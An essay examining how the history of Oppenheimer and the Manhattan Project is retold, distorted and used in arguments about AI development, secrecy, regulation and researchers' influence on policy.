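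Hinton also told the New York Times, as Fortune (2023) reported, that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in an interview with the same newspaper that year, paraphrasing Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. Oppenheimer's testimony was more qualified. He told Gray that if the United States had done nothing about the atom during the war, the Soviet Union might still have built a bomb, but not nearly so soon. He believed that American success, the publicity and the stolen information had made the bomb a higher priority in Moscow. This was conjecture, but what is known of Soviet spying supports it. On that view, somebody else would have done it, but later, and the delay might have mattered.

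### "Now I am become Death"

The footage of Oppenheimer recalling this line from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, comes from a 1965 NBC documentary, twenty years after the Trinity test. His brother Frank remembered him saying only "it worked" at the time. The New York Times reporter William Laurence left the line out of his first account, in September 1945. MIT Technology Review traces the earliest published version to a profile in Time in late 1948. Oppenheimer may have thought of the verse at Trinity, but nobody can show that he did.

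When Oppenheimer quoted the Bhagavad Gita's line about death, "the destroyer of worlds", he was probably comparing the bomb to the god Krishna and himself to Prince Arjuna, according to *Oppenheimer and the Gita* (Wellerstein, 2014). Many people instead hear him calling himself the destroyer. In the poem, Arjuna does not want to fight a war against his relatives and teachers. Krishna, who is his charioteer, tells him that fighting is his duty as a soldier and then reveals himself as death, and Arjuna goes into battle. What Oppenheimer said before the famous line fits this reading. In the longer transcript in Glostat's *J. Robert Oppenheimer "Now I am become death*, he says that if the bomb was needed to end the war and had a chance of doing so, "we thought that was the right thing to do". He spoke publicly of sin and terror, but according to Wellerstein he never said he regretted building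 the bomb or recommending its use.

The line now serves as a warning about AI. In *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, Gardels uses "destroyer of worlds" to convey the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear of what generative AI may do to societies. The engineer Emily Gorcenski thinks the quotation instead reassures people who build things. She has often heard it from weapons engineers, and sums up its appeal in *Oppenheimer and AI* (Gorcenski, 2023) as "Oppenheimer felt bad so we don't have to." She also calls him a terrible image of restraint, since he once considered contaminating German food with radioactive material, but only if it could kill half a million people. The scripture he quoted supports her view, because it is about a man who overcomes his scruples and does the job.

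### Blood on his hands

Oppenheimer met Truman on 25 October 1945. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as secretary of war, was the only other person there, and nobody recorded the conversation. In Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023), the historian Bill Black compares the surviving accounts, including these five.

| Account | Oppenheimer's words | Truman's response |
|---|---|---|
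| Truman's memo to Dean Acheson, May 1946 | His hands had blood on them | None given, but the memo calls him a "cry baby" scientist |
| Truman's version in David Lilienthal's journal, December 1946 | "I have blood on my hands" | The blood was on Truman's hands, and Oppenheimer should let him worry about it |
| Biography by Nuel Davis, 1968, who had interviewed Oppenheimer | He felt that "we have blood on our hands" | Tells him not to worry, because it will "all come out in the wash" |
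| Biography by Peter Michelmore, 1969, source unknown | "I feel I have blood on my hands" | Offers a handkerchief, then says they will work something out |
| Acheson in the New York Times, 1969 | "I have blood on my hands" | Tells Acheson afterwards: "He didn't set that bomb off. I did." |

Acheson claimed to have been in the room, but Truman's appointment calendar shows he was not. Black thinks Truman gave Acheson the angry speech months later, and that Acheson merged the two conversations over years of retelling. Black also doubts the handkerchief story. The replies Truman may have given Oppenheimer in person are not necessarily hostile, and Truman may have become angry only afterwards.

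In Christopher Nolan's film, Truman waves the handkerchief, tells Oppenheimer that people care who dropped the bomb, and calls him a crybaby as he leaves. Physics Today calls the scene "largely accurate", and Torenberg ranks it among the best-grounded dialogue in the film. The scene fairly represents Truman's opinion of Oppenheimer, but the confrontation is largely a composite. In an even ruder version that spread online in 2023, Truman calls him a "fucking cretin". Black traced that phrase to a 1970 French book that translated Acheson's "damn fool", and a 2004 English collection that seems to have translated the French back into English.

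Retellings also leave out what the two men had met to discuss. Oppenheimer wanted international regulation. Truman asked him when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman answered, "Never." The "cry baby" memo was Truman's reaction to a letter he was passing on, in which Oppenheimer criticised the coming naval tests at Bikini on technical grounds. Oppenheimer argued that a ship hit by an atomic bomb would obviously sink, and that laboratory experiments would show the effects of radiation better and more cheaply.

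### Guilt as a boast

The investor Marc Andreessen used the insult "crybaby" against people who warn about AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, June 2023) calls the sincere believers in AI risk "Baptists" and questions their motives. To explain why some of them keep building AI, he quotes a remark about Oppenheimer's show of remorse, attributed to John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He adds that Truman did not want the crybaby let in again, which combines the word from the 1946 memo with Acheson's story. Andreessen's manifesto that October listed Oppenheimer with Frankenstein and the Terminator as versions of a myth that "haunts our nightmares" (quoted in Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*).

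Black suspects that Oppenheimer's vanity did annoy Truman, because a physicist who took the guilt for the bomb was also taking the credit. The charge of vanity is somewhat fair against an executive who calls a technology potentially catastrophic while racing to build it. Gardels reports that Altman has wondered whether he did "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT, and Altman went on to launch its successors. The charge is much weaker against Hinton, who gave up his job. Neither man's vanity would affect whether the danger is real. Oppenheimer was right to expect an arms race, even if von Neumann was right about his character.

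### The prophet and the hearing

People who want AI regulated present Oppenheimer as an expert whom the government ignored. A US senator makes this argument in Scientific American, complaining that the country castigated "the man and the idea". The senator asks Congress to pass bills on children's privacy and algorithmic transparency, and to forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons. The film similarly portrays Oppenheimer as an outsider. Wellerstein objects that Oppenheimer's views were "pretty well-represented 'at the top' for quite some time", especially by Stimson. Oppenheimer helped shape official policy in 1946, and Truman heard his side before overruling him on the hydrogen bomb.

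In Beijing in 2023, Altman called for cooperation with Chinese scientists. Gardels fears that he could suffer as Oppenheimer did. In Gardels's account, Oppenheimer lost his security clearance for opposing the hydrogen bomb and favouring cooperation with adversaries. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing, according to Breaking Energy. The charges included his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, but also his many Communist friends and relatives, and he admitted having lied to security officers.

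Wellerstein calls the case against Oppenheimer political character assassination, and writes that Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, broke its rules and probably the law to punish him. He also finds it hard to argue that Oppenheimer met the security standards of 1954, or even today's. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the commission had not followed its own procedures, but it did not rule that Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance.

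Other scientists were alarmed by the effect on advice. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 214 scientists at the Argonne laboratory wrote to the commission in protest. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who could be punished when their recommendations became unpopular would be tempted to say what was politically safe. The same warning applies to any government that relies on AI researchers to tell it how dangerous their systems are, whether or not Altman resembles Oppenheimer.

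### The imagined bomb company

Torenberg's March 2026 essay for Andreessen's firm takes Truman's side for another reason, arguing that the state should decide how to use a decisive technology, whoever makes it. Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon. By Torenberg's account, the Pentagon wanted more access to Anthropic's AI than the company was willing to give.

In the essay, the reader is President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan. A private, venture-backed company called McBombalds, which also sells fast food, has just tested an atomic bomb. Truman tries to buy the two it has in stock. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, replies that his board is not comfortable with bombing cities. McBombalds will either hold a demonstration for Japanese observers or ship a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near a population centre. The company will also keep its own bombs,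 on which it can turn off the kill switch. Torenberg concedes that the right response is not obvious, but says that anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves it more.

People who make this argument about AI attribute James Franck's opinions to Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer told Stimson that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and he never claimed a veto. He could not have enforced one, because the Army controlled the bombs and Groves was directly responsible for Los Alamos. John Lansdale, a former security officer, testified in 1954 that the Army had opened Oppenheimer's mail and followed him whenever he left the project. Oppenheimer's job depended on Groves, who kept him on because he judged him loyal and essential, even though the local security office recommended against clearing him.

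An AI company owns what it makes, and like other suppliers it can turn down a customer or bargain over terms. Congress ended that freedom for atomic weapons in 1946, when it gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and made private bomb-making illegal. Congress has passed no such law for AI. If AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, as Torenberg assumes, the 1946 precedent is a reason for Congress to legislate, with hearings, amendments and a commission that answers to it, and not a reason for one company to accept whatever the Pentagon proposes.

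McBombalds also has a monopoly in the comparison, but the Pentagon can go to Anthropic's competitors, as it did when it signed with Google. Still, an AI company keeps more power over its product than the essay's critics may like. The physicists had no control over the bomb once the Army had it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can keep restricting or altering it after the sale. Voters did not choose the people who decide how, and Torenberg is right to ask what entitles them to do so.

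Torenberg writes that everyone simply assumed the government would control the bomb, but "the state" is a vague answer because officials did not agree on who in the government should control it. Wellerstein writes that Stimson took the question of Kyoto to Truman because he feared that Groves and his subordinates would not accept a civilian's authority over targets. The rule that only the president can order a nuclear attack began with Truman, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Establishes Sole Presidential Authority* (2023) points out. People had to choose that rule, because the technology did not determine who would have the authority.

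### Groves and the other builders

Some historians object to giving one physicist so large a part in the story. Peder Anker, a historian of science at New York University, blames the government for this emphasis in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Anker, 2025). On the day of Hiroshima, Stimson issued a statement that credited the development of the bomb largely to Oppenheimer's "genius" and leadership. Groves could have claimed the credit, but Anker thinks Groves and Stimson preferred a story about brilliant physicists, which drew attention away from the factories and the victims. The Library of Congress now lists 149 works with Oppenheimer's name in the title. Anker complains that readers of such books seldom learn about the segregated Black workers in the plants, the uranium miners who developed cancer, or the chemists and engineers, who outnumbered the physicists.

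The budget supports Anker, since Los Alamos received less than four per cent of the money. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He points out that Oppenheimer earned $10,000 a year and Roger Williams of the chemical company DuPont $26,400, but company executives generally earn more than professors. He also puts Williams in charge of Kellex, which worked on the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, but DuPont's main task was the plutonium works at Hanford. Stimson's words were about "the bomb itself", the part of the project that Oppenheimer did direct.

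Anker finds debates about scientists' moral responsibility fruitless, and thinks the military and political authorities who seek to use bombs should answer the moral questions about them. Torenberg admires the bomb's results far more, but divides the roles of scientists and authorities in much the same way. Oppenheimer's record is a problem for both views because he advised on the bomb's use as well as building it. Black asks where complicity ends if the man who merely built the bomb is complicit. A reasonable starting point is what each person knew and could decide. Groves could hold back a petition, Stimson could spare a city, and Oppenheimer could give or withhold his advice, while a machine operator at Oak Ridge often did not know what the plant was for.

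By that measure, the usual comparisons of Hinton and Altman to Oppenheimer are inaccurate. Hinton's ideas made the technology possible, but he did not control Google's spending or its contracts. Altman raises the money, hires the researchers and decides when to release a model, which puts him closer to Groves than to Oppenheimer. Comparing either man to Oppenheimer also leaves out the investors, chip makers and government customers, without whom neither could have built much.

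## Where the distorted versions come from and what they do to strategy

The statement that praised Oppenheimer's genius was part of a larger publicity effort. The officials who ran the Manhattan Project prepared its first public history before they had used a bomb, and that history still influences later accounts. Participants then retold the story in memoirs, Richard Rhodes in a prizewinning book, and Christopher Nolan in a film. People who use the story in arguments about AI usually cut it to a sentence or two with a moral.

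### The official version

In 1944 the project's leaders began to worry about the period between the bomb's first use and the laws that would control it. As Wellerstein recounts in *The Smyth Report* (2017), part of their answer was publicity. Arthur Page, a vice president of AT&T, wrote Truman's announcement of the bombing. The project also hired William Laurence of the New York Times to write articles that other newspapers could draw on or copy. *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story* (Drollette, 2026) describes this as co-opting the press, and says it produced a benevolent picture of atomic power that played down the human toll. When Japanese reports of radiation sickness reached American newspapers in August 1945, Groves firmly denied them.

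The most influential product was the Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which the government released within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Bush and Conant wanted citizens to know enough to debate atomic energy. Groves wanted to limit what the roughly half million people who had worked on the project could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report but had to keep everything else secret. The security rules allowed Smyth to include information that was already known, was fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs."

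Basic nuclear physics passed this test easily because much of it had been published before the war, while chemistry, metallurgy and engineering mostly did not. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose dissertation Wellerstein summarises, argues that these rules and Smyth's own interests produced a history centred on physicists, and that later histories kept that emphasis. Wellerstein gives more weight to professional pride, since physicists dominated the project's leadership, though not its staff. In August 1944 the divisions at Los Alamos defined by physics had a fifth of the personnel, only slightly more than administration.

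The historian Jimena Canales has suggested that officials hid the chemists' role so that the public would not associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein finds no document to support this. Officials did worry about the comparison, but only after Hiroshima, and Smyth had finished his text by 31 July. The physics-centred story misleads people, though nobody seems to have designed it to.

Retelling the bomb as mainly a set of brilliant ideas probably also makes secrecy look more powerful than it was, because it suggests that keeping a paper out of a journal might stop a rival. But what a rival could do with the paper also depended on having the coke, the ore and the separation plants.

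Stimson published the second official account, "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb", in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. Conant had urged him to answer critics of the bombing, and a young assistant, McGeorge Bundy, drafted much of the article. Stimson wrote that an invasion of Japan might have caused more than a million American casualties, a figure historians still dispute. He also wrote that the Interim Committee had carefully considered a warning or a demonstration and rejected both as impractical.

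Stimson's article is the source of much of the usual story, in which leaders weighed the alternatives and reluctantly chose the bomb. He wrote that the committee and its Scientific Panel had passed other scientists' suggestions to him and to the President, including a memorandum that questioned using the bomb at all. He evidently meant the Franck Report, but that report accepted military use under some conditions, and no one has shown that it reached Truman. A reader of the article would naturally conclude that the scientists' objections had been heard and rejected.

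### Memoirs, a book and a film

Attitudes to the bomb changed so much after Hiroshima that Wellerstein considers participants' memoirs unreliable guides to what they had thought before it. James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, told an interviewer in 1969 that he had realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "inevitable". He had started taking sleeping pills then and had not stopped in 28 years. There is no reason to doubt the insomnia, but by 1969 five countries had tested bombs, and Chadwick would have found it hard to remember a time when the outcome was still open. Robert Jungk's story about the German physicists' moral refusal also relied a good deal on what scientists said about themselves after the war.

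Groves made the opposite complaint, that historians' "preoccupation with pieces of paper" led them to ignore the character of the people involved. Wellerstein grants that Groves had a point, since people don't write everything down and not every document survives. But we know from documents what Groves did with Szilard's petition, and his recollections would be a poor substitute for them.

Rhodes worked from documents as well as interviews, and the main problem with his book is that people read it without reading later sources. It appeared in 1986, six years before the release of the Farm Hall transcripts and almost four decades before Park and colleagues translated the German papers on graphite. Anyone who learned the history only from Rhodes, as many people in AI seem to have done, will know the older version of the graphite story.

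Nolan had three hours and one main character, so he moved and merged conversations. He also left things out. Hiroshima and Nagasaki barely appear in the film, as Tooze (2026) points out in *Against historic normalization*.

Writers change the history most when they need it to make a point in one paragraph. The Common Dreams essay against a Manhattan Project for AI says that atomic scientists raised concerns during the war, that secrecy suppressed their dissent, and that the race with Germany was used to justify their continued work. All of this happened, but the fear of Germany came first, and hardly anyone dissented until that fear had gone. By putting the concerns first, the essay makes the scientists look reluctant from the beginning.

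A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes to Hitler the decision not to pursue a bomb, which Albert Speer made in June 1942. This simplification does little harm, because Germany did give up. A short version can also be accurate. *A Japanese scholar gives her personal view on J. Robert Oppenheimer*, published in the Bulletin in 2023, says physicists tried to steer the world away from an arms race "with mixed success", which is about right.

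### How one remark changed

A remark Oppenheimer made about scientific discoveries has turned into a rule about technology. Tallarita quotes the full remark, in which Oppenheimer said that the deep things in science are not found because they are useful, but "because it was possible to find them".

This is probably the remark Sam Altman was paraphrasing when he said that "technology happens because it is possible". His version is about technology rather than scientific discovery. It also implies that whatever is possible will happen, whereas Oppenheimer was explaining things people had already found.

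Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* treats the paraphrase as a Silicon Valley mantra about technology advancing, and argues against it. Tallarita uses Oppenheimer's original words but takes them to mean much the same thing, listing them among the reasons people think a breakthrough cannot be stopped. Tallarita observes that if the bomb or superintelligent AI is inevitable, there is no point in asking whether to build it.

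Oppenheimer's remark fits the discovery of fission well, since Otto Hahn and a colleague found it in a chemistry laboratory while looking for something else. But the bomb was a technology that needed a government willing to pay for it, and the remark cannot explain why one government built a bomb during the war and another did not.

### What each story recommends

Most strategies for influencing AI have a matching story about the atomic scientists. Some of these stories exaggerate what the strategy achieved, and others give the wrong reason for its failure.

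| Strategy | The story people tell | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Race | America had to beat Germany to the bomb | The fear was reasonable in 1941, but Germany stopped pursuing a bomb in 1942, and the project continued after the Allies learned this |
| Keep secrets | Fermi's silence about graphite cost Germany the bomb | Germans found the boron themselves but could not make purer graphite; Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design |
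| Resign | Rotblat's conscience set an example for his colleagues | His colleagues did not learn his reason, and the work went on without him |
| Petition | Truman read the scientists' plea and rejected it | Officials filed it before he could see it, and it allowed for use of the bomb on conditions |
| Advise from inside | The government ignored Oppenheimer | It followed his advice in June 1945, when he agreed with its plans, and overruled him on the hydrogen bomb |
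| Gain office | The scientists lost because other people made the decisions | Bush held high office and still lost arguments about Britain and postwar control |
| Seek a treaty | Better advocacy would have secured international control | The scientists persuaded Washington to propose it, but Stalin wanted his own bomb and neither government negotiated seriously |

A false story can do harm even when it leads people to a reasonable strategy. An AI company may have good reasons to protect its models, but if its managers believe that one withheld measurement stopped Germany, they may expect too much from secrecy and overlook its drawbacks. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that later agreements depend on. Similarly, a researcher who believes that Truman rejected a petition might give up on petitions, when the scientists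 would have done better to send theirs by a route that Groves did not control.

The table has no row for public lobbying because few people who write about AI tell the story of the campaign against the May–Johnson bill. The law that followed, the Atomic Energy Act, does come up. In *Who should hold the keys?* (Berger 2026), Marshall Herskovitz cites it as proof that private companies can build under federal control while the country still leads the world. His argument is about how to regulate companies, not what scientists can do to bring regulation about.

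### Did the scientists need power of their own?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis think the usual advice to researchers underestimates how hard it is to influence policy. In a report on how Szilard, Bohr and others tried to shape atomic policy, they conclude that expertise, fame, sound arguments and even meetings with leaders do not give anyone reliable influence, and that people have to make the decisions themselves to have it. Bohr's experience is good evidence for this. He had won a Nobel Prize, made a correct prediction and spoken with both Roosevelt and Churchill, and they responded by ordering enquiries into him.

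Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), which comes from the same research, compares Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for weapons research that would report directly to the President. He won over people in the Army, Navy and Congress, and above all Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. His meeting with Roosevelt then took less than ten minutes. Bush later admitted that his critics were right to call this a "grab" for money and authority by a small group acting outside established channels.

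Once Bush had the agency, he made everyone else use official channels. When Ernest Lawrence pressed him about uranium in 1941, Bush replied that he was "running the show" and that Lawrence could either work through the official procedure or stay outside it. When a British scientist urged Conant to speed up fission research, Conant ended the conversation because the man was speaking out of turn, and then forgot about it. Bush also set aside an unofficial copy of the British report on the bomb and waited months for the official one. The two men had some excuse, since they had to sort through a flood of proposals, all presented as essential to the war. But their conduct shows how a correct argument could fail because the wrong person had made it.

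Szilard was usually the wrong person to persuade officials. James Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "general demeanor and his desire to participate in policymaking" made a bad impression on him. Palladium connects that desire to a plan Szilard made in Berlin in the 1920s for a "Bund", an order of gifted young people who would live almost like monks and guide the state. He did think that scientists could solve political problems faster than politicians. But the Bund doesn't explain everything he did in the war, since neither his memorandum of March 1945 nor his petition would have put scientists in charge.

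The events of October 1945 are a difficult case for Burja and Lerangis. The young scientists who came to Washington held no office, yet they helped defeat a bill that Bush and Conant supported. One could answer that Burja and Lerangis meant reliable influence, which a single victory doesn't show. The scientists also lost the argument over secrecy in the final Act. But holding office didn't bring reliable influence either. Bush didn't get his way on postwar control, nor did David Lilienthal on the hydrogen bomb. If only the President's power counts as reliable, the advice is useless to almost everyone.

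Bush's career also suggests that scientists gained power on the condition that they largely stayed out of policy. According to Palladium, he knew how to make deals and generally left policy to the generals and statesmen. Szilard wanted a say in how the government used the bomb, and a scientist who followed Bush's example might get a budget and a staff but not that say. The same could happen to an AI researcher who takes a senior job to make the technology safer, if the employer regards safety as a technical matter and deployment as somebody else's decision.

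The thesis holds up better when weakened to the claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. The scientists who lobbied Congress learned this quickly. Palladium accepts that their campaign worked "to an extent", because civilians, though not scientists, took control of atomic energy. It gives Szilard most of the credit, whereas in Drueding's account he was one of many.

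Even the weaker version leaves out whether the scientists were free to speak. Szilard could not have talked to a reporter in July 1945 even if he had understood Washington perfectly.

### Is the comparison worth making?

Some scholars would rather drop the Manhattan Project from arguments about AI altogether. Martin and Halina wrote *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* in 2019, when calls for a crash programme in AI were already common. They argue that physicists had worked out the essential principles before the project began, so its managers faced a hard but well-defined engineering problem. The project also had an unusual concentration of refugee scientists, about $30 billion in today's money, and fear of Hitler as a motive. Nobody in 2019 had comparable principles for intelligence, an agreed test for success, or that much money for a single AI project.

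Some of these differences have since shrunk. Several technology companies now each spend more than $30 billion a year on data centres and chips, and they have built far more capable systems without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. The lack of a test for success is still a good objection to a government programme "to acquire AGI".

Martin and Halina accept one similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI, that technical specialists had little say over how others used their work. They cite the Franck Report as evidence and say it strongly urged that the bomb not be used militarily, but they leave out the passage allowing military use after a demonstration. Even two scholars who set out to correct a glib analogy repeated part of the usual story, which suggests that the story is hard to avoid.

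Tooze objects that comparing AI to the bomb obscures what is new about how AI is funded and owned, namely its dependence on debt, speculation and the hope of enormous private profit. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. He also argues that people who are uncertain about the future look for a precedent and tend to pick one whose ending they can live with. Comparing AI to the bomb is more comforting than it sounds, he thinks, because the world survived the nuclear arms race.

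The point about consolation applies to Rhodes, who expects societies to adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier inventions. It applies less to people who bring up the bomb because they fear extinction. The point about money is stronger and directly affects strategy. Szilard had to persuade a government that owned the whole enterprise and could have stopped it by order. Someone who wants an AI company to stop also has to deal with its investors and lenders. An essay in the South China Morning Post similarly criticizes the Genesis Mission, arguing that the American state owned the Manhattan Project but relies on technology companies' resources for the new one.

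Critics also object that the name can be used to justify extraordinary measures. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that a president who invokes the Manhattan Project implies an emergency serious enough to warrant them, although the United States has not declared war on China. The original project had very little civilian oversight. An article in Lawfare argues that the same comparison is responsible for the idea that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence decides a conflict, and that AGI will more likely be closer to a general-purpose technology. These criticisms are mainly about the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI", so someone could accept them all and still learn from the scientists' campaigns.

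Gibbons is more selective, finding the comparison useful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people may later misuse. But a missile can kill millions within an hour, while the harm from a model comes through many users over time. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also think AI policy can learn from nuclear governance, and they argue that countries should govern AI at home before trying to build international frameworks.

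Matias accepts the comparison but thinks it should involve different people. The public came to know the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin as independent critics of a missile defence system. According to Benjamin Wilson's book, they had sent Scientific American a draft that supported the system, and the editors steered them into opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time, and later scientists took them as models without knowing this. Matias concludes that people should ask who benefits when insiders warn about AI, and admits that independent researchers like himself also have a financial interest in calling for independent research.

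Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons by arguing that critics misunderstand how scholars use it. Few of the works in Hatz's review depend on a close resemblance between the two. Some borrow concepts, such as using deterrence theory to help describe rivalry between AI powers. Others look for failures to avoid, and these can draw lessons even from the differences between the technologies. Citing nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because it shows that governments have considered similar ones before.

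This addresses the complaint that AI and the bomb are too different, but not the complaint that people get the history wrong. How much those errors matter depends on how the history is used. A theorist can adapt deterrence without knowing what happened in Chicago in 1945, but someone looking for failures to avoid has to know why each attempt failed. Guarding against a general withholding a petition, for example, requires different precautions from guarding against a president rejecting it.

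### Do the stories change what people do?

Tallarita turned to Rhodes's book to learn why people build something they think might destroy civilisation, and lists several reasons. Builders regard the discovery as inevitable, or expect an enemy to make it first. Governments want the prestige. People who understand a danger may still not believe it will happen. In 1904, for example, the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the Earth, but he did not think it likely. Tallarita finds these reasons "eerily similar" to what AI developers say today, and takes this as a sign that some of the same forces are at work.

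That may be true, but many AI developers have read Rhodes, and if they sound like the physicists, they may have learned from him to describe themselves that way. In that case, their words are weak evidence that the same forces are driving them.

It is also unclear whether the stories affect decisions at all, because the evidence is anecdotal. Dario Amodei says he identifies with Szilard, a government commission asked for a new Manhattan Project, and Leopold Aschenbrenner used the graphite story to argue for secrecy. Each may already have preferred the strategy and chosen a story to suit it. People take opposite advice from the same book, which suggests that their preferences come first. Tallarita has worried about AI since reading a book on superintelligence in 2015, but admits that this "has not affected my life choices in any meaningful way".

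Hatz reviews histories, comparisons, models and policy proposals, but describes no experiment on how the nuclear comparison affects people who hear it. Psychologists have tested historical analogies in other fields. In 1981 Thomas Gilovich gave political science students an invented crisis in which a powerful country threatened a weaker one. Some students read a version with incidental details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars. Others read one that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. The first group recommended stronger intervention, although the details had no bearing on the right response.

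So a reminder of a historical event can influence the advice people give, at least among students with nothing at stake. Executives and officials who have thought about AI for years may be harder to sway, or they may be better at finding precedents for what they already want. A researcher could test this by giving people who work on AI either the popular account of Szilard's petition or the accurate one, and asking how they would raise a concern with their employer.
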